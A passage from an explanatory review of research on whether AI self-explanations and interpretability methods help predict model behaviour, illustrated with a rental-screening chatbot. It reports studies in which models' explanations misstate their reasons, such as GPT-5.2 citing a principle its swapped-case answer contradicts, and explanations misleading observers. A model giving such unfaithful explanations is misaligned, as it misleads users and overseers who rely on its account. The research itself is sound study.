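The gain over all questions is 33 points. If the observer had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have scored about 69% without the explanation and 85% with it, a gain of 16 points. About half the reported gain therefore comes from the scoring rule.

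A capable observer can also ignore the explanation and answer the question on its own. Experimenters often try to prevent this by including as many wrong outputs as right ones, as Hase and Bansal did in their study with students. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that this isn't enough. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from their biographies. Half of each classifier's outputs were wrong, so an observer who always gave the correct label would have scored 50%.

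On several datasets, observers scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. They had seen no explanations or past outputs, so they were probably making similar mistakes for similar reasons. On a set of film reviews, the observers gave the correct class almost every time, whatever information they were given.

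Explanations improved accuracy only slightly for three of the four observers and reduced it for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Poché and colleagues also explicitly told the observers to imitate the classifier, but this generally lowered their scores. They don't conclude that the observers ignored the explanations altogether. Their evidence is indirect here, because they studied classifiers on new texts, not language models explaining their own answers on edited texts. But any experiment with a strong observer could have the same problem.

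Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation removes only some of this effect, because an explanation may contain facts that help the observer solve the problem, such as those in the leaflet about which tenants tend to pay their rent.

### Do language models predict as people do?

Experimenters often use language models as observers in place of people because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on StrategyQA about as well as people agreed with one another (0.486 versus 0.504, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-3.5 scored only 0.339. The human observers had passed a qualifying exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies.

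*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a much poorer match between people's predictions and a model's. The researchers asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, choosing yes or no even if they were unsure. A model observer made the same predictions as the volunteers about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Explanations also helped people much less. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper presents this as evidence that explanations help people as well as models, but the evidence that they made people more confident is much stronger than the evidence that they made people more accurate.

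The volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. But their comments show that some abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail in the explanation that sounded relevant. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

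None of the other 2026 experiments in this section tested people. Their results are still relevant to someone who wants software to monitor a model's reasoning, because the monitor will be a language model too. They are much weaker evidence of whether a refused tenant would understand the chatbot better after reading its letter. An agency that wants to know this would have to test the letters on tenants.

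### Explanations that give away the answer

Changing the input makes it harder for an explanation to give away the answer, but some explanations still do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations that models write about themselves with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. A separate program found these parts by altering the text and recording how the output changed. Hong and Roth then put the result into a sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

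The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same short passage. The second question was the changed input, and the passage did not always contain the answer. The observer, GPT-5 mini, had to predict the exact words of each model's answer, or that the model would decline to answer. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
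|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before it answered | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's explanation after it answered | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by another model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer was the most helpful by a wide margin. With StrategyQA, however, neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study found that it had a clear advantage over explanations written afterwards. One possible reason for the difference is that reasoning about a passage can include facts relevant to the next question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had stated in its earlier reasoning that the passage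 doesn't mention this office. The observer correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer, but doing so required little understanding of how the model worked.

The table also shows that a gain depends on more than how much information an explanation contains. The version with the influential sentence and words helped less than the version with the sentence alone, even though it included everything in that version. The observer must have used the sentence less well when it also had the words.

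Poché and colleagues found a more obvious kind of leak. To stop observers from solving the task themselves, researchers sometimes replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Observers then have to work out what the labels mean from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only gave each label's real name, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method of its type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy like this in these experiments, so researchers can tell whether a high score comes from a good explanation or a leak.

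### What does a gain show about faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation, one that reflects the process behind the output, should help an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. This is reasonable, but an explanation can also help without being faithful. An observer can predict every output even from a false account of a system's internal steps, so they go too far in treating a normalised gain of 1 as a sign of perfect faithfulness.

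A false explanation can improve an observer's predictions for the same reason that the housing adviser predicted Model B well while believing it worked like Model A. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot decides by postcode but its explanation cites the applicant's low income, and that a rule about income matches its decisions on 80 of 100 changed applications. An observer who predicted 65 correctly without the explanation would gain 15 points by following that rule.

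Changing the income alone would expose the error. Single edits like this are better for separating features that usually change together, while Mayne and colleagues' real cases are better for testing how features work together. An experimenter who wants evidence of faithfulness should use both.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved normalised gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. So explanations from a model with no access to how the original one worked provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

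Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the family, to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs. The advantage was consistent, but it could have another cause. A model that usually gives cholesterol great weight might mention it in every explanation. This would help observers predict the model's other answers, even if cholesterol made no difference to the answer being explained.

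Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in a different way. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about how edits had changed Qwen's behaviour, and separately on data about Llama's. After training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. An earlier study that used planted cues with the same two models had found an advantage in self-prediction, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their results differ.

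An explanation can also be faithful without improving predictions. It may be true but irrelevant to the change, or the observer may already predict the model well. For instance, if the chatbot did refuse the applicant because of a low income, saying so wouldn't help anyone predict the effect of a missed payment.

A direct contradiction is stronger evidence. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. If the model would reliably swerve in the swapped case, the principle it stated can't have been the whole reason for its first choice.

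The word "reliably" matters because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should therefore not treat a single output as decisive. It also notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate, so the model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Mayne and colleagues checked how much of their result came from such variation. They had two models answer the changed questions repeatedly, then calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts each model's most common answer. This observer's normalised gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the real observers achieved about 35% for both. Random variation therefore explains only a minority of the failures.

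An applicant who only wants to know what to change may care more about whether an explanation improves prediction than whether it is faithful. But even if explanations improve prediction on average, an applicant can still receive a misleading letter. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases across the ten models listed. Explanations from newer, larger models still misled all five in roughly one case in fifteen.

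## Does knowing a system's inner workings let one predict it after a change?

An engineer at the letting agency can inspect a model's parameters and the activity of its units, so she doesn't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Whether this helps her predict the model depends on what changes. Gall's definition mentions inputs and parameters, but the engineer may face four kinds of change.

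| Change | In the rental case |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | An applicant states their income in another currency |
| Altered internal value | Someone overwrites unit u of the small rental network during one run |
| Edited parameter | The agency raises Model A's weight on rental history from 2 to 2.5 |
| Retraining | The agency fits the model again to newer records |

With Model A, she can easily predict the effect of editing a parameter. Raising the weight on history to 2.5 increases the first applicant's score from 3.5 to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0, so the agency approves. She can also predict the side effects, because every score rises by 0.5 for each year of history. Someone with four years of history, two missed payments and the same income would go from 3.5 to 5.5, which the agency may not have wanted.

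The calculation is easy because the weight on history affects the score by a single route, and nothing else in the formula alters its effect. In a large network, each unit passes its output to many others, and the same change in a unit's input can change its output by different amounts. Suppose a unit outputs 2H − 3M when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the 2 to 2.5 adds 0.5 to the output for an applicant with one year of history and no missed payments. It adds nothing for an applicant with one year and one missed payment, because 2H − 3M only rises from −1 to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0 for both. With billions of weights, the engineer can run the edited network to see what happens, but to predict the result beforehand she usually needs a shorter description of the network that stays accurate after the change.

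### Unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such descriptions help predict when a language model will be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier researchers had proposed and checked an algorithm for this that compares the price with each limit and then combines the results.

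The team used Distributed Alignment Search to find where the model represented such intermediate results on ordinary questions. They then changed details irrelevant to the task. A new currency format, for example, lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. For each new question, they copied the intermediate result into runs on familiar questions and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted. If they did, the model had probably carried out that step properly, and its answer to the new question was more likely to be right. The team calls this counterfactual simulation, but unlike Doshi-Velez and Kim's task of that name, it needs no human observer.

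The table compares this method with the model's confidence in the first words of its answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activity at the last word of the prompt. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The first figure in each cell is for familiar inputs and the second is for changed ones.

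| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, new currency format | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Working out who received something, names in another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

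The probe did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar price questions but much worse once the currency changed. It had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies correct answers but doesn't help produce them. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten changed settings and improved the average score across all ten by 13.84% over earlier methods. It helped less with multiple-choice questions, which cover so many subjects that researchers know little about how the model answers them beyond how it handles their shared format.

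Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some in early layers passed this causal test and still predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the values at these early locations properly whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, checking that unit v of the rental network holds the right income points wouldn't reveal a mistake in unit u.

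This is a limited kind of prediction. The method can flag a doubtful answer only after running the model on the new input, so it can't forecast what the model will do. It also requires a plausible algorithm to start from, and this version assumes that the model represents the algorithm's variables linearly.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a popular method for locating facts in a network gave almost no guidance on where to edit them. This is surprising because one would expect an engineer who knows where a network stores a fact to know where to change it.

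The method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model can no longer name the city it is in. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activity at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

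Hase's team traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They also replaced each fact with a false one, for example by making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Their main editing method, ROME, changes the weights in one chosen layer. They measured its success by

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability).

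Tracing did little to show where edits would work best. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, larger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits, the opposite of what we would expect if tracing showed where to edit.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in those experiments, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

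Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the model stores at another. The small rental network shows how this could happen. To get the first applicant approved, the engineer could raise the weight on history inside u or add 0.5 to v. Both edits give that applicant a score of 4.0. The second applicant has no rental history, so the first edit leaves their score at −1.5, but the second edit raises it to −1.0. A successful edit to one case therefore doesn't show where the network stores something, and the engineer should also predict how the edit will affect other cases.

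The experiment used short factual prompts and models that are now old, but later work supports its conclusion. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They found that the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as training the whole model for the desired behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

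Other researchers study unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that targeting the parameters that localisation methods select is not what makes unlearning succeed. It also points out that judging one localisation method by another's results shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* therefore chooses which parameters will store the knowledge before the model is trained on the data.

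Other evidence suggests that some knowledge of the internals helps. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to select the parts that extract a fact for the output, and that edits are more robust when they target the parts that look the fact up. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same and varied the model. With every algorithm, removing the unwanted knowledge did less damage to the rest in models that kept different knowledge more separate. So engineers may predict the side effects of an edit better if they know both where the unwanted knowledge is and how much it overlaps with everything else. Orgad and colleagues see great promise in such targeted repairs but call them "not yet fully practical".

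### Scrambling the parameters

An explanation that doesn't depend on a model's weights can't help anyone predict the effect of changing them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They explained a trained model's output, replaced the model's weights with random ones, and explained the output again. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't describe what the model has learned.

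One explanation of Model A is its gradient, which shows how a small increase in each feature affects the score. The gradient equals the model's three weights, (2, −3, 0.5). Replacing them with (−1, 4, 0.2) changes all three numbers in the explanation, so the gradient passes the test. A method that highlighted the largest number on the application form would fail, because it would highlight the same number whatever the weights were.

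Adebayo's team applied the test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They scrambled the network's layers one after another, starting with the one nearest the output. Gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the team scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. People may find such a map convincing simply because it outlines the object.

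Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled many layers. But the method also marks each part of the image as evidence for or against the label, and these marks soon bore no relation to the original ones, a change that someone judging by eye could have missed.

The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. If a method gives the same explanations when diagnoses are assigned to medical scans at random, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

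Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on modified tasks, so the test didn't distinguish between them. Researchers still use the test, sometimes to support stronger claims. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly when the weights did, and took this to suggest that the maps show what the model really sees, but the result shows only that they depend on the weights.

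### Requiring explanations to predict changes

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make prediction part of their definition of interpretability. The definition applies to attributions, which divide responsibility for an output among parts of the input or concepts inside the model. They measure the output by its logit, the score a language model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities.

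Someone should be able to use the attribution to calculate how an intervention will change the logit without running the altered model. The calculation must satisfy

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ (xi) is a chosen tolerance. They call this condition agreement. A model is inherently interpretable, for a given type of attribution and set of interventions, if its training procedure produces models that also meet four other conditions:

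- Nativeness: the variables in the attribution are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share, ζ (zeta), of the prediction, and the attribution reports what is left over.

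Suppose a language model screens tenants, and its logit for "refuse" is 2.2. An attribution assigns 1.2 of this to the concept "short rental history", 0.6 to "low income" and 0.4 to a remainder. It therefore predicts that switching off the first concept will lower the logit by 1.2. If the logit actually falls by 1.1, the prediction is off by 0.1, which is within a tolerance of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. The two named concepts account for 1.8 of the 2.2, or 82%, so the attribution would meet a coverage threshold of 80%.

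People can meet the tolerance and still predict a decision incorrectly. If an engineer predicts that a change to Model A will bring an applicant to 4.0 and the true score is 3.95, she is within 0.1, but the agency still refuses the applicant. The descriptions can mislead even when the numbers are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

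Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters, built to meet the conditions. Just before the output, a layer divides the model's internal activity into more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. The logit is the sum of their contributions. Removing one concept's contribution while holding the others fixed therefore changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount, so ξ is 0. Model A works the same way, since removing the first applicant's history points lowers the score by exactly 2.

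This exactness is easy to achieve because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so the total would be right even if the concepts were useless. To make the model rely on the concepts, the researchers randomly dropped parts of the remainder during training, among other measures. By their calculation, concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which have no human description, so the share from concepts people can read is lower.

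The evidence about the descriptions is also indirect. People rated how well concept names fitted lists of associated words from the training text. Names written by a language model scored 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other people scored 3.50. These ratings support the choice of names, but they don't show that each variable inside Steerling represents only what its name describes.

Exact agreement applies only to the last step of the calculation. It doesn't explain why earlier layers activated a concept, and the team doesn't claim to have made the whole model understandable. If an applicant changes a word on the form, those layers recalculate every concept, and the old contributions don't show what the new ones will be. None of the researchers' four interpretability metrics measures how far predicted changes differ from observed ones.

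Researchers tried to make an early version of the model, from before the later stages of training, write about each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. They did this by adding the concept's direction to the activity of earlier layers. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 |
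| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Concept's direction added inside the model | 1.072 | 0.972 |

Adding the direction produced more of the concept than prompting did but made the writing much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. They attribute both problems to training, which had not included such interventions. The intervention therefore did not meet their own validity condition, and its effects could not be predicted from the exact arithmetic at the last step.

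A model like Steerling can be reasonably capable. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, all four interpretability metrics improved with more computing power. But in the final third of Steerling's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap much more.

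### Retraining

Knowing how the current model works is least useful for predicting a retrained model. If the agency fits Model A to newer records, the engineer can't calculate the new weights from the old ones. She would need those records and the fitting procedure.

Madsen and colleagues note that even models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Steerling's design makes attributions easier to compare by keeping the list of named concepts fixed across training runs. But the parameters still differ, so one can't infer the contribution of "low income" in one model from its contribution in another. Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble an output, but the researchers don't claim that removing those texts and retraining would change the output.

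People can predict some results of training without knowing the mechanism. Madsen's team used smaller models to estimate that Steerling's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would be 2.61, and it was actually 2.72. A letting agency with enough past versions of its model might forecast the next version's average accuracy in the same way, but it wouldn't know whether that version would approve the first applicant.

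## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition for Steerling is exact, but it covers only attributions. Some researchers doubt that anyone can define interpretability in general so precisely. In a 2023 textbook, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy claimed that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues quote this claim and respond with their own definition.

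### Interpretability as a constraint

Training usually looks for the model with the lowest error on past cases. Rudin and others have proposed building interpretability into the same calculation. In a version that Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt from her work, training chooses the model f that minimises

average error of f + λ × interpretability penalty of f,

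subject to f meeting certain interpretability constraints. As in Rudin's search for short lists of rules, a larger λ gives up more accuracy for a lower penalty.

Suppose the penalty is the number of features. Model A uses three features and is wrong about 20% of tenants, while another model uses ten and is wrong about 15%. With λ at 0.01, Model A's total is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 and the other model's is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the agency should choose Model A. With λ at 0.005, the totals are 0.215 and 0.20, so it should choose the other model.

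The formula doesn't specify why the agency should count features or what the constraints should be. Laub and colleagues leave that to experts in each industry, who would list requirements that a model must all meet to be interpretable. Their own list for insurance has six requirements, some of them practical. A pricing model should show exactly how each rating factor affects the price and which factors interact and how, rank the factors by importance, and leave out those that hardly matter. Their model gives each factor its own small neural network and adds up the results, and nobody has to know what every parameter means.

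Laub and colleagues argue that such a list reduces disagreement about whether a model is interpretable, and it should once the experts have agreed on the list. But they drew up theirs partly by looking at older pricing models that actuaries already consider interpretable, so the formula still depends on an informal judgment. Model B would also meet the four requirements above, since it has one feature and no interactions, though a tenants' union might want different requirements.

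In the conference talk *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions". Both demands are reasonable, but researchers have to turn them into specific needs before they can measure anything. Once researchers have worked out those needs, they can express them in the constrained formula.

### Two routes to the same answer

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* tries to say what the constraint should be. Let m be the model, x an input, and h the user's own way of reasoning. Let τ (tau) be a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if

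h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x.

The paper calls this inference equivariance. Translating first and then reasoning must give the same result as running the model and then translating. For Model A and the first applicant, the test goes as follows:

1. Run Model A on (1, 0, 3). It outputs 0, which translates as "refuse".
2. Go back to the input and translate it as "one year of history, no missed payments, an income of 3,000".
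3. Give this description to a housing adviser who knows the formula. She gets 3.5, which is below 4, and concludes "refuse".
4. Compare the two answers.

They match, and they would match for any other applicant, so Model A is fully interpretable to her. Someone who knows only that "an income of 4,000 is enough" will be right about applicants with one year of history and no missed payments, but wrong about many others. Model A is partially interpretable to that person. Barbiero and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

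A bad translation can make the test impossible to pass. If the agency described incomes of 3,000 and 4,000 as "modest", the adviser would receive the same description of two applicants whom Model A treats differently, so no method of reasoning could get both right.

A surrogate passes the test only if it matches the model and the user's understanding matches the surrogate. If Model A is the surrogate for Model B, the test fails no matter how well the adviser understands Model A.

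The test can also cover parameters if the user's reasoning takes them as inputs, which makes the equation a good match for Gall's definition.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* also claims to capture Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Its equation captures "correctly" but not "efficiently", because it doesn't limit how long the user may take. The paper accepts that every function is interpretable in principle, because some h will always match it. For a huge network, that h might be a table too long for anyone to read.

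### Checking every input

Testing the equation directly means comparing the two routes for every possible input. If the application form had 30 yes-or-no questions, there would be 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways to fill it in, and the adviser would need 34 years to check them all at one comparison a second. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible versions. They wrongly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is still far too many to check. Testing a sample doesn't guarantee that the equation holds for the other inputs.

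Their solution is to check a small number of concepts instead of all the features. This relies on three assumptions:

- A few concepts keep nearly all the information in the input that is relevant to the output. Researchers often make this assumption about neural networks.
- Once someone knows the concepts, the remaining features reveal nothing more about the output.
- The translation is sound, meaning that the model's concept and the user's word apply to the same things. "Red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

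If the 30 answers matter only through five yes-or-no concepts, such as "pays reliably", the adviser has 2⁵ = 32 combinations to check. Someone must also establish that the model's "pays reliably" applies to the same people as the adviser's, which the theorem assumes.

The theorem also states that checking can take fewer steps than going through the full table only if these conditions hold. Its proof assumes that the checker goes through a table row by row, which isn't necessary for Model A. The adviser uses the same formula as the model, so she can prove that they always agree without testing any applicants.

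Even a perfect match doesn't show that the concepts have the right names. Suppose a model approves people who have both a long history and a good income, and someone swaps the two labels. The adviser, who also requires both, will still predict every decision correctly. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this and say the labels need separate evidence. Causal abstraction, which has a similar form, also depends on the choice of mapping.

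They are less convincing on Miller's definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. They argue that the concepts and parameters that screen off everything else are exactly the causes of the output. But their condition is statistical. In a town where everyone in a postcode earns the same income and no two postcodes share an income, knowing an applicant's income means the postcode reveals nothing more about Model B's decision. Income would therefore pass the test even though Model B never receives it.

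### Defining interpretability by what stays the same

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) adds a procedure for deriving definitions. A researcher first states what a particular user needs, then rewrites each need as a symmetry, a property that stays the same under a certain kind of change. Different needs lead to different theories, much as different postulates lead to different geometries.

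They work this out for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to calculate. Their theory has three premises.

| Premise | Symmetry | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and user mean the same by each concept | A change that raises a concept for the user also raises it for the model | If another missed payment makes an applicant "riskier" to the officer, the model's score for "risky" must rise too |
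| The output depends only on shared concepts | A change that leaves every concept the same leaves the output the same | Retyping the form in another font doesn't affect the decision |
| The user can follow how the concepts combine | The formula is unchanged by the operations that define a manageable class of formulas | Averaging the first applicant's scores at incomes of 2,000 and 4,000 gives the score at 3,000 |

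The operation in the last row picks out linear formulas, for which

f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

For the first applicant, Model A gives a score of 3 at an income of 2,000 and 4 at an income of 4,000. The average, 3.5, matches the applicant's actual score. If Model A squared income instead of halving it, the income points at 2, 3 and 4 thousand would be 4, 9 and 16. The average of 4 and 16 is 10, not 9, so the formula would fail this test. Other operations can be used to identify formulas that ignore a given concept or stay constant within fixed ranges.

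Each symmetry then becomes a constraint that researchers can use in training or to measure an existing model. They can add a penalty for breaking it, which generally gives only approximate results on the training data, or design the model so that it can't break it. If z is the input, a model designed to satisfy all three has the form

f(z) = F(c₁(z), …, cₖ(z)),

where c₁ to cₖ are the concepts and F belongs to the class that the user can follow. This fills in the constraint that the optimisation formula left blank. Model A has this form if history, missed payments and income are the concepts. Model B has it only if the user accepts postcode as a concept.

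*The Standard Interpretable Model* says that building the constraints into the design guarantees them for all inputs, even unfamiliar ones. For the first premise, however, its proof covers only the pairs of examples that people ranked for training. A model could order all of those pairs correctly and still rank two new applicants in the wrong order of risk.

The constraints do allow some informative measurements. To test whether models apply the word "red" as people do, the researchers made copies of an image of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red. Three models that relate images to text often put the copies in the wrong order, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the researchers swapped the images' positions. The researchers corrected one model's ordering without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest of several examples already sorted by redness.

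They also measured whether the output of the language model Qwen2.5 depended on the reasoning it wrote. On their scale, 0 means that the symmetry holds and 1 means that the model breaks it completely. The scores were above 0.8, and the researchers conclude that such reasoning is not interpretable. Yet Hong and Roth found that reasoning written before an answer helped an observer predict answers to other questions. Both results can be true, because the symmetry concerns what the output depends on, while Hong and Roth measured how well an observer could predict answers.

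### Can a model keep its accuracy and the symmetries?

A model that uses only named concepts loses any other information in the input. *The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes adding a component called a residual, which corrects the concept-based prediction using information the concepts leave out. The residual must not affect how the concept-based part learns. Ideally, changing a concept should have the same effect on the output whether the residual is on or off. The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

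The researchers tested this with small language models trained on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the design they recommend did best of the four interpretable models. The claim in the paper's abstract that such models match ordinary ones is stronger than this result supports.

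The claim itself also has a problem. Suppose the agency gives Model A a residual, which is a network that reads the postcode. The first applicant's score rises from 3.5 to 4.2, so the agency approves. A neighbour in the next postcode has identical history, payments and income, but their score drops to 3.3, so the agency refuses. The adviser can still say that a missed payment would take exactly 3 points off either score. But she can't use the shared concepts to explain why the decisions differ, which the second premise requires.

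When the researchers switched off the residual in their recommended model, its perplexity returned to about the level of the concept-only model. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one and respond predictably when someone changes a concept, but not that the whole model is both accurate and interpretable by the paper's own premises.

### How hard is it to answer questions about a model?

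Interpretability can be defined by computational complexity, without describing the user. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a model's decisions. The type that requires less computation is more interpretable for that question.

One of their questions is which smallest set of features guarantees a decision. For the first applicant, one year of history and an income of 3,000 guarantee refusal, whatever the payment record. Neither is enough alone, because a long enough history or a high enough income would lead to approval. The table gives their results for models with yes-or-no features. "Easy" means that some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such algorithm is known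 and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If part of the form is blank, how many ways of completing it lead to approval? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

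This supports the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models. A linear model is better for an applicant who wants to know which facts led to a refusal, while a tree is better for a regulator who wants to count how many kinds of applicant the agency would approve.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the approach from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour. They proved that, under standard assumptions, finding a sufficient set of features for a linear model is harder globally than for one decision, while for decision trees and neural networks it is easier globally.

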